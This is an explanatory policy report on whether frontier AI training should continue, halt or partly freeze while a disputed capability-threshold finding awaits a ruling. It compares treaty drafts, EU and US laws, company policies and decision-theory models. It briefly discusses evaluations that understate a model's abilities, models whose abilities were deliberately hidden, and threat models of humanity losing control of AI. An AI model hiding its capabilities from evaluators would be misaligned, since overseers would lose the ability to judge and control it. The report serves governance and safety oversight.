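# Whether Frontier AI Training Continues or Pauses During a Dispute over a Capability Threshold

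## Threshold disputes and the three interim rules

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Some companies' safety policies, and many proposals for regulating these models, rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must respond, for instance by stopping training. One example is the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. When one party formally claims that a model has reached a threshold and another party disputes this, the claim becomes a contested finding. Weeks or months may pass before anyone with authority rules on it, and an interim rule determines what may happen to training until then. The three main options are to let training continue, to stop it automatically, or to stop some activities while the rest go on.

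### How models gain capabilities and how evaluators test them

Developers first pretrain a model, which learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a multi-country expert review. Developers then refine the model in post-training. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and penalises those that do not. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model does what they want.

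Either stage can push a model past a threshold. The usual measure of pretraining is loss, which is how well the raw model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. An inspector who tracked only loss would have seen almost no difference between them.

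During a run, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which training can resume. Evaluators can test a checkpoint without waiting for the finished model. A capability evaluation gives the model tasks in a field such as hacking or biology and scores the results. Evaluators often put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it plan, use tools and work over many steps. They also cap the number of tokens (fragments of text) it may read and write.

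These choices explain much of why two competent evaluators can disagree about the same model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, using token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size on most of them. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the point where published tests normally stop, and newer models reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what new models can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models through the same general-assistant tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if attempts spoiled by a software fault count as failures. People may also interpret the same evidence differently.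 METR's evaluators had access to internal company data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both they and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain.

### A dispute at a joint laboratory

Several researchers have proposed that states develop the most powerful models together in one institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these plans, including a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" and a "Multinational AGI Consortium". No such institution exists, so the following case is invented.

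Several states run a joint laboratory under an agreement that sets a capability threshold for autonomous cyberattack. The laboratory is 60% of the way through a training run when one evaluation team reports that the latest checkpoint has crossed the threshold. Another team tests the same checkpoint and disagrees. The reporting team allowed the model, say, 50 million tokens per task, while the dissenting team allowed one million. Under the agreement, the question goes to an adjudicator, a panel of experts, which expects to need 90 days to decide.

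The dispute begins with the finding, a formal report that names the checkpoint, the threshold and the test conditions. When the laboratory or a member state files an objection, the finding becomes contested and the interim period begins. In the evidence stage, which probably takes up most of the 90 days, the panel gets access to the checkpoint and the test logs, hears both teams, and perhaps orders fresh tests with an agreed budget and scaffold. The panel then issues its ruling, which the losing side may appeal. A careful agreement specifies in advance whether the ruling takes effect at once or waits for the appeal. If it waits, a party that benefits from the interim rule can lose on day 90 and still keep that benefit for some months by appealing.

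If the whole run takes T days, 0.4T days of training remain when the dispute starts. If training continues, it will finish before the ruling whenever 0.4T is less than 90, which means any run shorter than 225 days. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so in most versions of the case the panel would rule on a finished model, probably a more capable one than the checkpoint the two teams argued about.

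### The interim rules and the reversal deadline

Under the continuation rule, the laboratory keeps training until the adjudicator establishes a crossing. The reporting team's finding starts a procedure and nothing else.

Under an automatic halt, a qualifying finding stops training at once, without a further vote. The agreement has to define a qualifying finding, including who may file one and what evidence it must contain, since otherwise any member state with a grievance could stop the run.

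A partial freeze stops named activities and allows the rest. For example, the laboratory might have to suspend all further training of the disputed model but could continue safety research and keep its older models in service.

Each interim rule can come with a reversal deadline, a fixed date on which another rule replaces it if the adjudicator has not yet ruled. The joint laboratory's agreement might halt training for 120 days and then let it resume, or let training continue for 30 days and then halt it. The deadline also determines who gains from delay, since a slow panel helps the laboratory under the 120-day halt and hurts it under the 30-day grace period. Treaty drafts already contain related time limits. For example, under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), emergency changes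 to computing limits lapse after thirty days unless a council approves them.

The interim rule is separate from the standard of proof, which determines how much evidence the adjudicator needs for a final ruling and which side must supply it. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions on the standard of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and recommends designing tests that would persuade them and the public beyond doubt. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the developer to provide affirmative evidence of safety. Either position is compatible with any interim rule. For example, an agreement could halt training on a bare finding and still require the reporting team to prove its case at the hearing, much as the police may hold a suspect whom the court presumes innocent.

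In practice, the burden of proof can affect how long a halt lasts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A laboratory that must prove its model lacks the capability may therefore never be able to do so, and an automatic halt with no reversal deadline could last indefinitely.

### Stopping a run and starting it again

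Halting a training run is technically fairly easy, because runs stop all the time. The best public figures come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzes a 504-chip cluster that trained a 102-billion-parameter language model. During the main phase of pretraining, the system saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours. Each save took an estimated 18 seconds, and about 30 in later phases. Loading a checkpoint and the training data at the start of a session took 33 minutes on average. Sessions that ended abnormally lost about an hour of work, but an ordered halt can avoid that loss because operators can save a checkpoint before stopping. Larger clusters fail more often. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours.

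Restarts do not always work at the first attempt. Only four of the 12 automatic retry sequences that Lablup analysed succeeded, and a laboratory with a hundred thousand chips would have problems that one with 504 does not. But these delays would last hours, or perhaps days, in an interim period of 90 days.

The larger loss is the work that the chips and staff would otherwise have done. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sort a company's computing by use: serving customers, research that improves capabilities, other research, safeguards, and idle machines. In their illustrative example, capabilities research falls from 66% of the total in normal times to 20% during a slowdown, when serving customers takes 51%. A commercial developer can therefore recover part of the cost of a halt by selling the freed capacity. The joint laboratory, if it has no customers, would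 have to use its chips for something else, such as safety research or the panel's own tests, or leave them idle. Outsiders can also use such figures to check that a halt is real. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computing, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

Staff are harder to deal with because researchers with no run to look after can still spend the 90 days inventing better training methods. When the laboratory resumes, it has the same checkpoint as before but possibly a faster way to train it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such discovered but unused progress an overhang, which allows developers to catch up very quickly once the restriction ends. They add that almost every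 proposal for slowing AI down creates an overhang, and that the time gained may still be worth it.

A halt in training also does not stop anyone from using the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes internal deployment, where a developer uses a system for its own purposes, from external deployment to customers or the public, and both from release, which means giving others access to the underlying model. The joint laboratory could halt its run on the day of the finding and still use the disputed checkpoint for its own research that evening. To restrict use during a halt, the agreement needs separate clauses on internal use and public access.

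Evaluation is different because the panel cannot rule without it, and a badly drafted halt could block some of it. One way to find out what a model can do is to train it a little further, and Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors might do this to bring out abilities that a company has deliberately hidden. A ban on all training would also rule out this test unless the agreement makes an exception for it.

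### The case for each rule

The case for the continuation rule begins with the possibility that a contested finding is wrong, since competent people reject it. Even a correct test result may not show that the model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's argument that answering questions about biology, for example, is some way short of helping a non-expert to make a weapon. Stopping a multinational project for 90 days is also expensive, and rivals outside the agreement will not stop with it. Letting training continue takes no powers away from the panel, which can still order the laboratory to lock away or delete the finished model if it finds on day 90 that the model crossed the threshold.

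That remedy works only if the model is still under control on day 90, and the case for an automatic halt starts from this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's policy for triggering a halt only once a model has passed the critical threshold, because the model may already be dangerous during development, before anyone detects the capability. On this view, findings tend to come late, and another 90 days of training makes matters worse. A needless halt is also the less serious error, since the laboratory loses three months but keeps its checkpoint, whereas a laboratory that wrongly continues may have built something it cannot contain. Test results support the reporting team too, because a model that broke into the network under fair conditions has shown that it can, while one that did not may only have run out of tokens.

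A partial freeze is meant to keep most of that protection while requiring states to give up less, which should make them more willing to sign and obey the agreement. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the simplest restriction would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining computing power to improve safety and allows outside access to models, which spreads knowledge of what the models can do. Both reasons apply to the joint laboratory, where safety research done during the dispute might help resolve it.

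It is hard to decide what a freeze should forbid. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues support such a limit but think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than allow work that speeds up progress. The joint laboratory's freeze should therefore cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and forbid any doubtful experiment until the panel rules.

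## What treaty drafts, laws and company policies say about the interim

Few published rules for frontier AI explicitly specify what a developer may do with a disputed model while the dispute is pending. Most control either the start of a training run or the release of a finished model. What is allowed in between usually depends on clauses about vetoes, approvals and expiry dates, and sometimes no clause covers it. The most detailed provision for this period is in a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

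### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote their draft to stop anyone from building superintelligence. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, supervises a Coalition Technical Body of expert staff. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, unless the Technical Body authorises an exception, and lets anyone do a run below 10²² without asking. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the joint laboratory's run would be illegal from its first day. Disputes about capability can arise only over runs between the two limits.

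Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They limit the number of computing operations instead, which both sides can count.

Under Article IV, a run in the middle band cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the facility have both approved it in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes, and neither has a deadline. If they disagree or never reply, the run does not start.

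Once training is under way, the default changes, and training continues unless the Technical Body orders a pause. It can do so if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" through its monitoring, which may include asking for checkpoints, but it is not required to, even after a bad test result. A pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the same body deems the run safe. Article II defines twenty terms, but "worrisome" is not one of them.

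The draft is stricter about computing limits. A state that discovers a training run above them must report and halt it immediately, and the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. The halt is automatic, presumably because a count of operations is harder to dispute than the result of a capability test.

Article VII goes further by requiring an operator to switch off any group of chips whose activity the Technical Body judges it cannot verify, even if nobody has shown that the chips were doing anything forbidden. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. A laboratory that obstructs inspectors during a dispute over capabilities could therefore lose the use of its hardware on this separate ground.

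The head of the Technical Body can make emergency changes to the computing limits alone, but these expire after thirty days unless the Council approves them by consensus. A single government on the Council that prefers the old, looser limit can therefore restore it by refusing to agree.

Article XI deals with disputes between states. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state may ask the Council to help adjudicate. Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable of hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they resort to force, but Article XI sets no deadline for any step after the clarification. It also has no rule on training during the dispute. If the Technical Body has ordered a pause, the pause continues. Otherwise, the training run continues.

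### Whether a Council member could veto a pause on its own developer

As the draft stands, a Council member could veto an order pausing its own developer's training run. The Technical Body issues pause orders, and Article III lets each Council member veto its decisions, with no exception for a member whose own developer is involved. The explanatory notes support this reading, since they praise the Technical Body's speed but add that its decisions are subject to a veto by any Council member. The United States could therefore restart an American company's run the same day it was ordered to pause, and China could do the same for a Chinese company.

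The other government would have few good options. Its inspectors could have refused the run before it started, but Article IV does not let them withdraw their approval later. It could complain to the Council, but the vetoing state can block both a ruling and a surprise inspection. Article XII allows a state to act alone, as a last resort, against work aimed at superintelligence that violates the agreement, and the permitted measures include sabotage and military strikes. The justification would be weak here, because the run had approval and kept within the limits, so the complaining state would have to rely on Article I's general ban on activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. It could also withdraw from the agreement, but that takes twelve months' notice and means giving up its own large chip clusters.

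So a pause lasts only if both powers accept it, and in a contested case one of them probably will not. In defence of the draft, both governments would probably refuse to sign without a veto, and the computing limits are low enough that pause orders should seldom matter much. That defence would not work for an agreement that allowed frontier training and relied on a capability threshold.

The obvious fix is to bar a member from vetoing a pause on its own developer, but on a two-member Council this would let China alone decide how long an American training run stays paused, and the United States alone decide for a Chinese run. The two might more easily agree that a veto takes effect only after a fixed period, such as thirty days, to leave time to review the evidence before training resumes.

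### The version on the book's website

A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same computing limits, power to pause a run and timetable for complaints, but a different default for new runs. Under its *Article IV*, a run counts as approved if the international agency does not respond within thirty days, whereas the other version blocks a run if the agency does not respond.

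The agency can avoid this result by giving notice that it needs more time, and it may do so any number of times. States can appeal against "excessive delays" to the agency's director or its Executive Council, though the article does not define "excessive". The thirty-day rule protects developers whose applications have been forgotten, but it does little to stop a reviewer with doubts from extending the review.

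In this version, the Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. No single country has a veto, so a government that wanted to overturn a pause on its own company would need allies. Emergency changes to the limits still lapse after thirty days without approval, but if the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting can keep them in force. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. These rules make a contested pause much more likely to last, but they also make the treaty harder for Washington and Beijing to accept, which may be why the later draft has a Council of two.

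### Limits that expire and pauses that spread to rivals

States that have stopped or limited training can also disagree for years about when it is safe to lift the restriction. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that a limit on computing end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The extension also needs agreement, so in a complete deadlock the limit expires and states that want to train beyond it can do so.

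Finke rates a fixed end date high for verifiability, since anyone can check whether it has passed, and low for accuracy, because five years may pass without AI becoming any safer to develop. Developers who expect the limit to end will also spend the last months preparing to train as much as possible. The same objection applies on a smaller scale to a 120-day halt at the joint laboratory, where the staff would know the restart date in advance.

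Finke's proposal also lets a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, while the draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants members to be able to respond before an outside country catches up. The notice period is longer than the joint laboratory's 90-day hearing, so a government that gave notice on the day of a contested finding would still belong to the agreement when the panel ruled. Finke thinks limits based directly on capability are possible in principle and might never need relaxing, but nobody has yet written a definition of a capability level that still works when a developer tries to get round it.

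Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed tying a pause to test results in *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. Under their scheme, when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development activities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list this scheme among those in which evaluations determine whether development may continue.

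In the terms used here, this is a partial freeze that extends to competitors. Including them answers one of the main objections to stopping, which is that rivals carry on. It works best when everyone accepts the test result. In a contested case, rivals would have to stop work over a finding that the model's own developer rejects, and a voluntary scheme would probably not survive many such disputes.

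### Laws in force in Europe and the US states

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider can argue that its model is an exception, but if the European Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, in which case the provider must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider. Providers of classified models must test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a provider to stop training while it contests the classification.

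Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model, demand measures to reduce its risks, and restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The last three powers are the strongest, and they apply to sales. The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer to an interim rule for training, because companies that sign it promise to proceed with development only if they themselves judge the systemic risks acceptable. The promise does not settle what happens if an outside evaluator disagrees.

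American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but let the developer decide whether to continue training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Neither law has a rule on halting a disputed run, which is unsurprising because such a rule would go well beyond existing industry practice.

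### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers the interim in much more detail. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a separate bill made from part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

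The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private assessor. If the assessor decides that its earlier favourable report no longer holds because of new capabilities, it must report this to the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the assessor has seven more to give an opinion on that response. The developer must send both to the Department of Commerce within 21 days of receiving the assessor's report, and may continue training throughout this process.

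Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The referral is only "for consideration", and the Secretary has no deadline for acting on it. Up to this point, the bill lets training continue.

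The default changes when the Secretary serves a provisional order. To do so, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of imminent risk, and can skip advance notice if there is no time for it. The order takes effect at once and can suspend all development, deployment and internal use of the model, or only named activities. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by moving the run to a near-identical checkpoint.

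The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after that ruling or 45 days after service, whichever comes first. If the developer requests a hearing on the first day, the ruling is due by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38. If it waits until the tenth day, the ruling is due by day 40 and the order lapses by day 45. To keep the model frozen, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

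If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order without ruling on the request. If the Secretary misses the 30-day limit and still has not ruled by day 45, the halt ends, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on materially the same facts. Delay therefore works against the side that ordered the halt, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues an idle Technical Body can leave a run paused indefinitely. The developer also has a reason to be prompt, because if it does not request a hearing within ten days, the Secretary may go straight to a final order.

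Final orders last 90 days. The Secretary can renew them any number of times, but must make a new finding each time based on the facts at that time. A provisional and a final order together could stop a training run for about 135 days before the first renewal.

The main weakness is that the Secretary both issues the order and decides the objection to it, perhaps through a hearing officer the Secretary chooses. The FRONTIER Act partly compensates by requiring the Secretary to show the developer the evidence and bear the burden of proving that it is adequate. But except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

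A team could also prove that a model had crossed a capability threshold and still fail to justify an order. A model that can break into defended networks may pose no imminent risk while it is kept in a secure laboratory. The joint laboratory's two teams disagreed about ability, and under this bill the winning team would still have to show that the ability was likely to lead to disaster. It would have to do so quickly, because the provisional order would expire halfway through the panel's 90 days.

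Another clause would make the procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's latest models (Duncan 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). Under this clause, if a later administration did the same and cited imminent catastrophic risk, the developer could ask a court to block the restriction.

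The bill's progress has been slower than its deadlines. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking a September committee session on the bill and new language on containing AI systems. In mid-September, Representative Lori Trahan's press release *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced another attempt to get House leaders to act on AI.

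### Other American proposals

Other federal measures mostly concern finished models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing frontier models, but it is formally voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

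The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, must evaluate models before release. CAISI cannot block a release, and if it misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. The institute notes that the requirement therefore works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Under the FRONTIER Act, a missed deadline also favours the developer, but a provisional order can first stop the work for up to 45 days.

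In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed its *Advanced AI Framework* to governments. One option in it would make the responsible agency go to court for any remedy. If catastrophic risk were imminent, the agency could impose a provisional remedy first, which would be reversed "after a set period if a court does not uphold" it. Anthropic does not suggest how long that period should be. The listed remedies are fines, bans on deploying further models, and limits on access to models already in use, so a company in dispute with the agency could keep training. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise asks for government power to block or reverse a model's release.

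### Company policies

Until any of these proposals becomes law, a company's own policy is often the only rule that could stop a training run. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework focuses on release and requires an internal governance body to accept the safety case for a model at a critical capability level before the company makes it generally available. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026.

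These policies have the same gap as the European code of practice. The company employs or selects the evaluators, rules on their findings, and can rewrite the policy. If an outside evaluator reports that a model has crossed a threshold and management disagrees, the dispute is not a contested finding as this report uses the term, because nobody with authority over the company has to rule on it. In effect, the company has a continuation rule with no deadline, unless its managers choose to stop training.

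Amodei defends the flexibility, writing that when Anthropic fixed a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, minor measures could take up most of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks were not on the list. That is a fair argument for revising the tests, but a weaker one for leaving open whether training continues during a dispute. A company could remain free to change its tests and still commit to stopping training for a fixed number of days whenever a named outside evaluator reports that a model has crossed the threshold.

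### The interim rules compared

| Text and situation | Interim rule | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, approval of a new run | No training | None | The run does not start |
| Scher and colleagues, pause order | Halt, subject to veto by any Council member | None | The pause lasts until the Technical Body lifts it or a member vetoes it |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency change to limits | New limit applies at once | 30 days | The old limit returns |
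| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, approval of a new run | No training | 30 days, extendable without limit | The run may start |
| Finke, limit on computing | Limit stays in force | 5 years | The limit ends unless the parties extend it by 2 years |
| EU AI Act, designation by the Commission | Training may continue, with added duties | Provider may seek reassessment after 6 months | The designation stands |
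| FRONTIER Act, assessor's referral | Training continues | 72 hours to refer, none for the Secretary to act | Training continues |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Full halt or partial freeze | 45 days at most | Work may resume unless a final order is in force |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Full halt or partial freeze | 90 days, renewable | Work may resume |
| Framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology | Release waits for CAISI's evaluation | Fixed period | The developer may release the model |
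| Anthropic, provisional remedy | Deployment restricted, training continues | A set period of unstated length | The restriction ends unless a court upholds it |

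## Decision theory on halting under uncertainty

Drafters must choose an interim rule before anyone knows whether a given finding is right. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a simple method for this. The drafters estimate each rule's loss if the finding is correct and its loss if the finding is wrong, weight the two losses by their probabilities, and pick the rule with the lowest expected loss.

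### The basic comparison

Let p be the probability that the model crossed the threshold, L the lasting loss from continuing if it did, and C the cost of halting if it did not. The expected loss is pL if training continues and (1 − p)C if it halts. A halt that turns out to be justified counts as costless here, because the agreement would have required one anyway. Halting is therefore better when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

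In an example with invented figures, idle chips and staff cost the joint laboratory $10 million a day, so a 90-day halt costs $0.9 billion. L is $6 billion, which could be the expected damage if a crossing carries a 1% chance of a $600 billion disaster. The break-even probability of a crossing is then 0.9/6.9, or about 0.13. The laboratory should halt if the probability is higher than that, even if the panel will probably clear the model.

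L includes only the harm that remains after the ruling. If the panel can undo 80% of the harm on day 90, for instance by locking the finished model away, L falls to $1.2 billion and the break-even probability rises to 0.43.

For an automatic halt, p is the share of all qualifying findings that turn out to be correct, rather than a judgement about one case, because the rule applies to every such finding. With these figures, the rule does more good than harm if more than about one in eight findings is correct. An agreement that makes findings easy to file will attract weaker ones, which lowers p and weakens the case for halting automatically.

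### The same rule in injunction law

Judges face this problem when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the other side until the trial. In a 1978 article, *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions*, the legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued that courts should minimise the irreparable loss of rights that hasty decisions are likely to cause. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), the judge Richard Posner expressed the standard analysis as a formula, in which a judge should grant the injunction only if P × Hp exceeds (1 − P) × Hd. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the injunction is refused, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if it is granted. If the reporting team is the plaintiff and the laboratory is the defendant, P, Hp and Hd correspond to p,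 L and C.

The case concerned Hospital Products, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers that had cut off its distributor, leaving the distributor with unsold stock estimated at between $10 million and almost $30 million. Money can usually repair that kind of loss after a trial, but it probably could not here, because Hospital Products was insolvent and might never pay. That made the harm irreparable, though the same loss would have been ordinary if a richer company had caused it. Similarly, how much of the harm from 90 more days of training can be repaired could depend on how well the laboratory is protected against theft.

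The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to compensate Hospital Products if the injunction proved wrongful. An AI agreement could require a similar deposit from any state that files a finding. The deposit would discourage frivolous findings and make a halt fairer to the other members, but it would not lower C for the members as a whole, because the chips would still stand idle.

Posner counts harm to third parties on whichever side of the formula it belongs. This matters a good deal for AI because most victims of an autonomous cyberattack would have no connection to either evaluation team.

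He also wrote that he was not offering a new legal standard, and admitted that judges usually cannot quantify the factors. Nobody in the stapler case had put a figure on the distributor's loss. In a separate opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will described the formula as a novelty that the court had not needed to decide the case. He noted the criticism that it virtually abolished trial judges' customary discretion. The members of an AI agreement might welcome that loss of discretion, since they would want to know in advance what a finding will trigger. The lack of reliable numbers is a bigger problem for them. If the true value of L is a tenth of the estimate, the break-even probability rises from 0.13 to 0.60, and if it is ten times the estimate, the probability falls to 0.015.

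### Adding a partial freeze

Suppose a partial freeze costs 30% as much as a full halt and prevents 80% of the lasting loss. If the finding is wrong, the freeze wastes $0.27 billion. If it is right, the freeze fails to prevent $1.2 billion of the loss. The expected losses, in billions of dollars, depend on p as follows.

| Probability of a crossing | Continue | Halt | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
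| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 3.60 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

The freeze is best when p is between about 0.05 and 0.34. The laboratory should carry on below that range and stop completely above it. The freeze is also a reasonable choice for members who cannot agree on p, because it is never the worst of the three options in this table.

However, the freeze has only a small advantage over a halt. At p = 0.3, it has to prevent at least 75.5% of the loss to beat a full halt. If it prevents only half the loss, for example because staff improve the model through activities that the freeze allows, its expected loss rises to $1.09 billion, compared with $0.63 billion for a halt. The freeze is then the best option only when p is between about 0.08 and 0.17. In general, a freeze can be the best option only if the share of the harm it prevents is larger than the share of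 the halting cost it incurs, so a freeze that costs 30% as much as a halt and prevents 25% of the harm is never the best option.

Leaks of this size are plausible. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, describes projections by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a company delayed a pretraining run by six weeks but continued its other research and development, the group projects that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two or three days later, though it thinks its model slightly understates the delay. It expects a larger effect from a rule that keeps each new model out of AI research for its first 14 days. That rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over the work. These model estimates have wide uncertainty, and days of delay don't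 measure harm prevented. They do suggest that which activities are frozen can matter more than how long the freeze lasts.

The ranking also changes if L is catastrophic. If L rises from $6 billion to $600 billion and nothing else changes, the expected loss at p = 0.3 is $180 billion from continuing, $36 billion from the freeze and still $0.63 billion from a halt. The freeze now fails because 20% of such a large loss is still far more than a halt costs. The freeze is the best option only when p is between about 0.06% and 0.5%.

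Some researchers would put L higher still. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect near-term superintelligence to lead by default to humanity losing control, and probably to extinction. They favour a worldwide halt until researchers have justified confidence that they can proceed safely, which might take decades. They list slower benefits from AI among the halt's drawbacks, but if L represents extinction, almost any p is large enough to satisfy the inequality.

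The formula is hard to use for settling disputes when L is very high. No capability test can tell a 0.1% chance of a crossing from a 1% chance, so the result depends on who estimates L and hardly at all on the evidence about the model. The estimate should at least cover only the extra loss from training this model for 90 more days. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone can still believe that one disputed cyberattack model adds only slightly to that danger.

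### Option value

The calculation so far assumes that the panel always rules correctly on day 90. A temporary halt would make little sense if the ruling had no value.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. They showed that if development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, even a planner who does not mind risk should develop less today than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Waiting lets the planner use the new information to decide whether to build, and the extra value of keeping that choice open is now usually called option value. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year, finding that planners who replace uncertain payoffs with their averages choose the irreversible course too often.

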